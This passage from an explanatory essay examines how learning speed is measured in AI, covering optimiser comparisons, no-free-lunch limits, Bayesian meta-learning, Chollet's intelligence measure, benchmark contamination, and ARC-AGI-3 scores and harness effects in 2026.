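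The ranking of two optimisers can also depend on whether they are compared using the same amount of data or the same training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two small language tasks and two image tasks. On the smaller language task, Muon's area under the loss curve was 3.3% better than AdamW's for the same data, but 7.0% worse for the same training time, because each Muon update takes longer. On the image tasks, Muon did better by both measures.

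### What a faster learner has fitted

Even with an agreed measure, a speed test does not show why a learner is fast. A model with a single weight w makes the possible reasons easy to separate. Each task has the loss ½(w − c)², so the weight has to reach the task's target c. Across tasks, c has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. The learner takes one gradient step of size 0.5, which halves its distance from c and cuts the loss to a quarter. If it starts at w₀ and the mean of c is m, its expected loss after the step is

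0.125 × [(w₀ − m)² + 1].

On new tasks from this distribution, starting at 0 gives an expected loss of 1.25. An outer loop that adjusts the starting point would move it to 3, where the expected loss is 0.125, a tenth as large.

The advantage disappears if the tasks change. When the mean of c moves to −3, the learner that starts at 3 ends with a loss of 4.625, while the one that starts at 0 still gets 1.25. An outer loop could instead leave the start at 0 and learn a step size of 0.9, which reduces the loss to 0.05 under either mean. But that learner fails if the curvature of the loss triples, because every step of size 0.9 then takes the weight further from the target, while a step size of 0.5 still works.

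| Learner | Mean 3 | Mean −3 | Mean 3, triple curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0, step size 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Starts at 3, step size 0.5 | 0.125 | 4.625 | 0.375 |
| Starts at 0, step size 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 43.35 |

Both outer loops made the learner faster by fitting it to something the training tasks had in common. The starting point of 3 fits where the targets lie, and the step size of 0.9 fits the curvature of the loss. A better outer loop would fit the curvature even more closely by choosing a step size of exactly 1, which solves every one of these tasks in a single step but also diverges when the curvature triples.

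The measure of speed affects how large these advantages look. To bring the expected loss below 0.01 with a step size of 0.5, the learner needs five steps from 0 and three from 3. After the mean moves to −3, it needs six steps from 3. The tenfold advantage in loss therefore saves only two steps, and the much larger disadvantage adds only one. A better step size helps at every step, whereas a better start gives the learner only a fixed lead. With a step size of 0.9, the learner needs two steps under either mean.

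Dahl and colleagues saw the curvature problem in a real network. They trained an image classifier with AdamW and with an older method, Nesterov momentum, which had the lower test error (3.8% against 4.1%). They then changed how far the filters in the network's last block move between positions. This small change raised the sharpest curvature at the start of training from 32 to 1,052. Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was almost unchanged at 4.2%. Nesterov recovered to 3.8% when they increased its step size gradually at the beginning of the run. A speed test on only one version of the network would have given a misleading comparison of the two methods.

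### No free lunch, and its limits

The no-free-lunch theorems show that some such fit is unavoidable. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states that no algorithm beats any other when their performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems of a given type. Suppose ten objects each have a yes-or-no label, and a learner has seen nine of the labels. Each possible labelling in which the tenth label is yes has a counterpart that is identical except that the tenth label is no. Any rule for guessing the tenth label is therefore right in exactly half of all labellings.

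The theorems don't prove that general-purpose learning is impossible, though people often cite them as proof. They average uniformly over all problems, and almost all of those have no pattern to learn. Of all lists of yes-or-no labels of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the list. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. The 2011 paper proves that some algorithms beat others under a weighting of this kind. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) concludes that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems the world contains, and that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning from data with simple structure.

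François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) applies the theorems to people. Humans are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points, a problem that resembles ordinary navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that human intelligence is broad but specialised, and that no system is general except in relation to some range of tasks. A system can still be generally adaptable in this sense, but anyone who claims that it is has to specify the range of tasks.

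### What a fully trained meta-learner becomes

For meta-learners that store what they learn in an internal state, as RL² does, there is a theory of exactly what the outer loop fits. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, consider a network that predicts a sequence one item at a time. For each sequence, the program draws a task θ with probability P(θ), and the network never learns which task it is. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the item that came next. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is

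π(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past), summed over all tasks θ.

This is Bayesian prediction. It starts with the probability of each task in training, raises the probability of tasks that fit what has happened so far, and averages their predictions. The outer loop moves the network towards this procedure by reducing the average loss, without anyone programming it in.

Suppose each task is to predict the flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely in training, the ideal probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in t flips, is (h + 1)/(t + 2). Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten flips and found that its internal states formed a pattern that closely resembled a table of these counts.

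The training distribution determines how fast such a learner adapts. Suppose a second learner trained only on nearly fair coins, so that it starts as if it had already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. With a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the first learner's average predicted probability of heads reaches 70% after 4 flips, and the second learner's after 200. But the second learner is better with a fair coin. After two heads in a row, it predicts a 51% chance of another, while the first learner predicts 75%. Each is the best possible learner for its own training distribution, and neither is faster in general.

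Ortega and colleagues also give a limit on how much a Bayesian learner can lose by not knowing the task in advance:

total extra loss on task θ ≤ log₂(1 / P(θ)) bits.

The extra loss is at most 3 bits on a task that makes up an eighth of the training distribution, and at most about 20 bits on a one-in-a-million task. It has no limit on a task with zero probability in training. The theory therefore guarantees fast learning on common training tasks, but its guarantee is weaker for rare ones and doesn't cover tasks from outside the distribution.

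Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction problems and four problems with two slot machines, all simple enough that the ideal strategy could be calculated. After training, the networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the ideal agent's. The researchers then compared the networks with the ideal agent internally by learning to translate the states of each into those of the other. Translating the networks' states into the ideal agent's preserved the outputs well, but the reverse was less reliable. The researchers suspect the networks keep unnecessary details, such as the order of heads and tails.

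The theory assumes that the outer loop finds the best solution and that the network can represent it. Harder problems may break either assumption, as when RL² performed worse than the Gittins index with 50 slot machines. Falling short of the ideal can also help, as it did for the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on a limited set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues list generalisation beyond the training distribution as an open problem. They know of no adequate formal language to describe which properties of the training tasks would produce it.

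A test of learning speed on new tasks drawn from the training distribution mostly measures how close the outer loop came to this ideal. A successful outer loop should produce fast learning on such tasks, whether or not the system can adapt to other kinds of task.

### Counting what the learner already knew

Chollet's proposal is to measure how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill. Put roughly, his formula is

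intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ P(C) × difficulty / (priors + experience) ].

Value is how much the tester cares about the task, and skill is the level that counts as solving it. The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to this level, weighted by its probability P(C), so a system that succeeds only some of the time scores lower. The remaining terms refer to the shortest program that solves the task:

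- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system already has at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, on the same scale. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
- Difficulty (in full, generalisation difficulty) is the share still missing from the initial system combined with the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly.

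Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is "true". A program that stores the first two points and copies the label of the nearer one is longer, but it labels the third point correctly. If the simplest rule had worked, the task would have had no generalisation difficulty, and solving it would have added nothing to the score.

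The next table applies the last part of the formula to three imaginary learners that reach the same skill.

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Difficulty / (priors + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Slow | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Well prepared | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Chollet's formula ranks the well-prepared learner last because it had little left to learn, although an ordinary speed test would rank it first for needing the least experience.

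Nobody can apply the formula directly, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program that does a job. Chollet offers it as a useful guide rather than the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence, and a test of adaptability requires only this weaker claim.

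Meta-learning raises a harder problem, because its outer loop supplies both knowledge and a way of learning. Chollet wants testers to account for prior knowledge about the world but not for learning strategies, because the test should measure those strategies. He admits that the line between the two is partly subjective. In the example with one weight, the starting value of 3 is knowledge about where the answers lie. The step size of 0.9 contains no information about any particular answer, so it is closer to a strategy, but it also fails on tasks with a different curvature.

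Because priors are hard to measure, Chollet suggests controlling them through the design of the test. Its tasks should require no language or other learned knowledge, only a stated list of things that humans probably know from birth: objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry. He built ARC on this principle, and Hu and colleagues later used its puzzles in their agent search. He also says that testers should not use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, a rule that, taken strictly, would exclude every large language model.

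### Prior knowledge in a pretrained model

It is hard even to tell whether a pretrained model's training data contained a particular test problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that restate a test problem in different words or whose solution is enough to solve it. They searched all of the fine-tuning data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data is public. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for at least 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. Developers filter their training data, but the best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and almost none of the MBPP ones.

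The researchers then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored close to chance there, so a small improvement might not have shown. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers estimate for real training data, accuracy still rose by 10 or 11 points on the half it had not trained on. A tester who looked only at the scores on that half would mistake the gain for general reasoning ability, when the model had mainly become better at one benchmark's style of problem.

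Removing every duplicate would not ensure that learning speed measures adaptability, because a model can also have practised the same kind of task. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of school mathematics questions. A model that has seen 3 of them may need to reason its way through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Both would answer an unseen question at the same speed, but only the model that had seen 3 would have shown adaptation.

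Testers can avoid part of the problem by inventing the material. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) describes CL-Bench, for which experts wrote material such as the complete legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language, spending about 20 hours on each. Without this material, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it knew almost none of the answers beforehand. This check is easy to run and useful, but it shows only that the content is new. A model that has read thousands of real legal codes has practised applying one, even if it has never seen the fictional country's laws.

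### How tuning hides preparation

Some of an optimiser's preparation takes place just before the run that researchers time. They try several learning rates, keep the best and report the speed of the run that used it. If they tune a new method more carefully than the old one, the new method will look faster than it is.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how much the baseline's tuning affects such comparisons. Many papers on new optimisers compare them with AdamW run at the settings from the GPT-3 paper. On a language model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser that only matched a well-tuned AdamW would therefore seem to double the speed of training, which is the gain many of these papers report.

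Wen and colleagues then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers thoroughly, adjusting one setting at a time until no change improved the results. They measured speed-up as the data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the data the other optimiser needed. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on models with 1.2 billion parameters the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have been fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW.

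The rankings also depended on the length of training. Muon was the best choice with up to four times the standard amount of data for a model's size, but the optimisers Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. The optimisers' loss curves sometimes crossed several times as the learning rate fell towards the end of training, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs. They measured speed by the amount of data used, arguing that a good implementation keeps the extra computation of methods like Muon below 10%. In the small language tasks where Muon lost to AdamW on time, measuring speed by data instead would have changed the winner.

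Dahl and colleagues identified further ways to bias a comparison between optimisers. They tested 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers on eight problems. Each combination, when used for all eight, did at least 16.9% worse on at least one problem than the best combination for that problem. The range of settings searched also affects the results. With 20 trials, AdamW reached a median error of 23.3% on ImageNet with a narrow search range, and 24.3% with a broad range that included the narrow one.

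A method can appear faster just because it was tuned for a different goal. When Dahl and colleagues planned AdamW runs of 186,666 and 233,333 steps, the median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%. The longer plan took 25% more steps to reach almost the same error because its learning rate fell more slowly. A researcher who tunes a new method for speed and compares it with an earlier one tuned for accuracy can therefore report a 25% gain that comes entirely from the schedule.

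### AlgoPerf's answer

To deal with these problems, Dahl and colleagues designed AlgoPerf, the benchmark from which Rezk and colleagues took four problems to retest VeLO. It measures the time an optimiser needs to reach a set validation target on fixed hardware. The problems include speech recognition, translation and reconstructing medical scans. Each entry must include its tuning procedure, under one of two sets of rules:

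- With external tuning, the entrant supplies a range of settings, and the organisers try five combinations from it. Only the fastest counts. They do this five times and take the median.
- With self-tuning, the optimiser gets no outside help, and any time it spends trying out settings counts towards its result.

An entry's score depends on how many problems it solves and how close it comes to the fastest entry on each.

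*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which drew 18 entries. The external-tuning winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW. The self-tuning winner, Schedule Free AdamW, was about 8% faster than its own baseline. No entry reached the target on all eight main problems. Distributed Shampoo won because it was reliable across different problems, although it was the fastest on only two of the eight and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

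On the seven problems that both winners solved, Distributed Shampoo was about 24% faster than Schedule Free AdamW. However, its result counted only the best of five attempts at each problem. If all five take equally long, it used roughly four times as much machine time as Schedule Free AdamW. Which optimiser is faster therefore depends on whether the user can run five machines in parallel.

Average speed can also hide failures. An entry called CASPR Adaptive had valid results on only four of the eight problems, yet it came third in average speed-up. The average counts a failed run as if it had succeeded just after the time limit, so the penalty for failing is small.

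AlgoPerf's test of new problems was less informative. The organisers added variants of six problems, with changes such as a different activation function, and an entry that failed on a variant lost its score for the original. Leaving out the variants would have changed the order of only two entries. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend replacing them with one or two completely different problems, though they note that the variants may have discouraged overfitting. By October 2026 the self-tuning rules had become stricter. According to *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), entrants must use one fixed configuration on nine problems, and the time limit is 1.5 times that for external tuning, down from three times.

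AlgoPerf is a fair test of speed on known kinds of problem, but it gives entrants information they would have to find out for themselves on a new one. As Kasimbeg and colleagues point out, the targets show what error is achievable, and the time limits show roughly how long training should take. Entrants can design an optimiser's whole learning-rate schedule around these.

### When speed is good evidence

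Despite these problems, there is a good case for measuring learning speed rather than skill. Developers can raise skill on a known task to almost any level with enough data or built-in knowledge. A system that starts without the solution has to work it out from evidence, and a speed test measures how much evidence it needs. Speed can still reflect general adaptability even though fast learning always depends on a fit to something the tasks share. A preference for simple explanations is such a fit, and it helps with so many real problems that it seems reasonable to call it general.

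This argument works only if the test tasks vary in the features the learner may have fitted. In the one-weight example, a tester who changed only the mean would think the step size of 0.9 was generally good, and one who changed only the curvature would think the same of the starting value of 3. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not expose either mistake. If a claim covers many kinds of task, the number of kinds tested matters more than the number of tasks, for much the same reason that Baxter's learner needs many tasks and not just many examples.

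The tester also needs to know where each system started. One that goes from 60% to 70% after two examples reaches 70% sooner than one that goes from 20% to 70% after four, but it has learned much less. Testers can show this difference by reporting the score before any learning or by running the system without adaptation, as in the experiments that revealed feature reuse in few-shot image classifiers. They can test a language model without the new material, as was done with CL-Bench.

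Researchers should choose the cut-off before the test and publish the whole learning curve, so readers can see whether a later cut-off would change the ranking. Chollet adds that every system compared should be able to reach the chosen skill level, because comparing efficiency means little when systems end up with very different skill levels. The total should include failed runs and tuning trials.

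Whether to count the computing time spent on outer-loop training depends on the purpose of the comparison. An engineer who downloads VeLO to train one network can ignore that time. But anyone who uses VeLO's speed as evidence of how efficiently a system can learn has to count it, or show that VeLO is just as fast on problems that this training did not prepare it for.

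## ARC-AGI-3, a test that counts actions in unfamiliar games

Chollet's original ARC puzzles give every solver the same few examples at once, so they test whether a system finds a rule but not how much evidence it needs. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, released their successor, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small computer games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so it measures how much evidence the player needs.

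### The games

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reaction speed doesn't matter. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

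Like the original ARC puzzles, the games require only knowledge that people probably have from birth. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and avoid conventions such as green meaning "go". The foundation set up its own studio to design them. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, and wanted such a program to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts outside the tutorial levels.

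The designers published 25 of the games as a demonstration. They use another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because those models run on their providers' servers. They reserve the last 55, which are fully private, for an annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. This separates practice from test better than the few-shot image benchmarks did, although every task is still a turn-based puzzle on a coloured grid.

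### Relative human action efficiency

The score is called relative human action efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the player completes, it is

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is a human baseline for the same level. If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, it earns (10/100)² = 1%. Twice the human's actions earn 25%. Without the square, they would earn 50%, which the designers considered too generous. A level that the player doesn't complete scores zero.

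In official tests, ARC Prize saves money by stopping a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, so the 1% example could not occur.

The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score. The formula applies the cap before squaring, so a level solved in few actions can contribute up to 132%, though the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%.

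A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. If a system matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth and fails the sixth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels can't make up for failing later ones. The total score is the average over all games.

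Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for an hour or run a program between two moves without affecting its score.

### Which human sets the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game without having seen it before, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it.

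The baseline for each level was originally the second-best player's number of actions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in April 2026, explains why ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median. In at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could rule out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. ARC Prize also raised the cap from 1 to 1.15, because a player who was well ahead on every level but one could still score below 100%.

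Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions. An AI system that takes 40 scores (24/40)² = 36% under the old baseline and (30/40)² = 56% under the new one. The average effect of the change was much smaller, about half a percentage point for both people and AI, according to ARC Prize. A small effect is expected for AI, because the models of the time completed very few levels, and an incomplete level scores zero under either baseline. The change could matter more for a system that completes most levels at close to human speed.

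The median covers only the people who completed the level, so it doesn't describe a typical participant. According to ARC Prize's figures, people completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two people finished two of the games, so the baseline for the last level of each is the slower person's result. A score of 100% therefore means completing every level of every game about as efficiently as the people who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

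### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best frontier model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2%. A much simpler system had scored 12.58% in a preview contest in 2025, although on only three hidden games. It used a small network that learned which actions changed the picture.

ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by the next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both scored below 1% and that ARC Prize attributed this to three recurring kinds of error. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 soon raised the record to 30.2%.

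The largest jump came in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the semi-private games, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that supplies a model's inputs, memory and tools. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from the shorter version.

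ARC Prize released its latest results on 4 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, using the adapter, became the first model to reach 100%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
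| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

Tufa Labs won the separate competition with 72.56%. Entrants could not use models like Astra, because ARC Prize's rules require them to publish their code and run it without internet access. This score isn't comparable with those in the table, because entrants could design their systems specifically for these games. But it shows that a high score doesn't require the largest commercial models.

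### What happens when a model keeps its reasoning

The harness comparison began with Sol's low score in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the official harness discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.

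The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 40 pictures of the game at 4,096 cells each. A person takes about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so a model could lose its record of the start of a level before it reached the end.

When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model was unchanged, and it produced a sixth as much output. Some of the errors that ARC Prize had found in earlier models may have had the same cause, since a model that loses its plan after each move will appear unable to plan.

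Chollet largely accepted the criticism. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings fair if they are available to every user and weren't developed for this benchmark. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The two models' scores may not be directly comparable, because they probably come from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% quadrupled a record set on the semi-private games, which are harder.

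ARC Prize then tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
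| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the adapter, but with the standard harness the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to work out the game again before every move depends heavily on how much it can think each time. Where both harnesses led to a solution, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

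With effort set to none, the same model scores 35.2% or 96.7% depending on what it can remember between moves, so neither figure measures the model alone. This setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the 61.5-point gap may come from how the adapter keeps the game's history. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports the separate effects of retained reasoning and compaction.

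With the standard harness, the model oddly did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning effort at all. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward. At low effort, it may do that thinking in private, where the harness discards it. Recording the length of the visible replies at each setting could test this.

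Astra's 99.9% score depended on both the model and its harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same games without the harness's two kinds of memory support, so the harness accounts for the last 37 points. But a weaker model with similar support would not have come close to 99.9%. Sol had both kinds of support in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on easier games. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore goes too far in giving the harness most of the credit.

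### Two harnesses for two questions

ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its provider built for it. The foundation still believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

The adapter seems the better choice for measuring how quickly a system learns, because memory is part of the learner. An RL² agent could not learn if its internal state were reset after each step, and the human testers also kept their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard harness tests the narrower skill of learning when a model must pass everything on in written notes. That skill is useful, and Astra was good at it. It invented a shorthand for each game to record the lengths of moving parts, the position of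 each control and the order of planned moves.

Retained reasoning and compaction help with any long task, but other harnesses contain more knowledge of the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

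That result is less impressive than it looks. When the score on a game was below 80, the researchers reran the game with more reasoning effort and kept the better score. Anyone can also study the public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves. For these reasons, ARC Prize never reports public scores on its official leaderboard.

An early test showed that a specialised harness can help a model on one unfamiliar game and not on another. Researchers at Duke University built the harness around three public games, and it let the model search its record of past moves with code. On a variant of one game the researchers had not seen, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On another unseen game, the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards general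 intelligence, but predicted that their most general ideas would be built into the models' own services. Later results give some support to both the conclusion and the prediction. Retained reasoning and compaction became part of the official tests, and Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's designers, won first place with co-authors in the 2026 paper competition for a system that searches a complete game history with code.

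NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Results like these show how much a better harness can improve performance without changing the model, which matters for self-improving agents such as the DGM because those agents rewrite their own harness. But people designed these harnesses, so the results do not show that an agent would find the same improvements by itself.

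### What an action count leaves out

ARC Prize counts actions to measure efficiency the same way for people and machines. Each action is a unit of experience, so the count approximates the experience term in Chollet's definition of intelligence. In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game.

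The foundation also noticed that frontier models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do. If this pattern holds, the action count adds less than its designers hoped, because most of the difference between models comes from how many levels they complete. The cap also means that a system that needs half as many actions as the human gets no more credit than one that needs 13% fewer than the human.

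The score does not depend on how much computation a system uses. If two systems each finish a level in 12 actions, they get the same score, even if one of them first tried a million sequences of moves in its own simulation of the game. ARC Prize saw this kind of behaviour when it tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict where patrols would go and check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together. The human testers had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

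The leaderboard reports cost separately. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. The gap would be far larger if only the brain's energy were counted, because most of the fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize calculates that the same amount of energy, bought as electricity, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Prices for running models also change quickly, without affecting the number of actions a system needs.

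The action count's largest omission is what the system learned before the test. A person and a model may both take 20 actions on a new level, but the count doesn't show how many similar games either has played. The designers tried to control for this by making the games unfamiliar, but their experience with the two earlier benchmarks shows why that is difficult.

### How the earlier ARC tests became familiar

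ARC Prize kept the official test puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and its harder 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2, out of public view, which prevented models from memorising the answers. But the hidden puzzles were similar to the public ones, so a developer could have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. A new test puzzle will then be similar to one the model has practised, so the model needs to learn little or nothing during the test.

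The foundation believes that this happened with frontier models, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a 2025 test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of digits, and the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet its reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits.

This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material. It does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or how much its familiarity with the format raised its score. The 2026 competition gives some idea of how much preparation can raise scores. Faisal reports that the top score on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small has little general knowledge, so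 most of its score must come from preparation for this type of puzzle and from learning during the test.

ARC-AGI-3 has stronger protection because its hidden games use different mechanics from the public ones. A developer who generated thousands of variations on the 25 public games would still not cover most of what the test contains. But developers can also generate entirely new games in the same format, and a tester couldn't tell from the hidden games or the action count that a model had practised on them. ARC Prize tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but an outside tester can't inspect a commercial model's training data.

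This leaves two explanations for the rise from 0.5% to 100% in under nine months. The models may have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules, or their training may have begun to include many similar games. Both could be true. Astra's notes and programs favour the first explanation, since they show it working out and checking the rules of particular games. They also count against the ARC-AGI-3 paper's claim in April that AI reasoning remained tied to knowledge of the subject. Games in a format no model has trained on would test that claim better than more games of the same kind.

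### After saturation

ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this when it published Astra's results, though it called them meaningful progress towards generalisation. The games have three properties that many real problems lack: fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal describes its target as the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. ARC Prize is also exploring how to measure recursive self-improvement. Counting actions will not be enough, because it measures how quickly one fixed system learns one game. A test of self-improvement would have to compare successive versions of a system, as improvement@k does for meta agents.

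The existing games could still supply the tasks. An agent could rewrite its own harness using the public games, and the hidden games would test whether each version of the agent produced a better harness than the last. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness, which leaves about 30 points to gain, but a ready-made adapter already closes that gap. Testing whether an agent can improve on what engineers have built would therefore require harder games or a weaker model.
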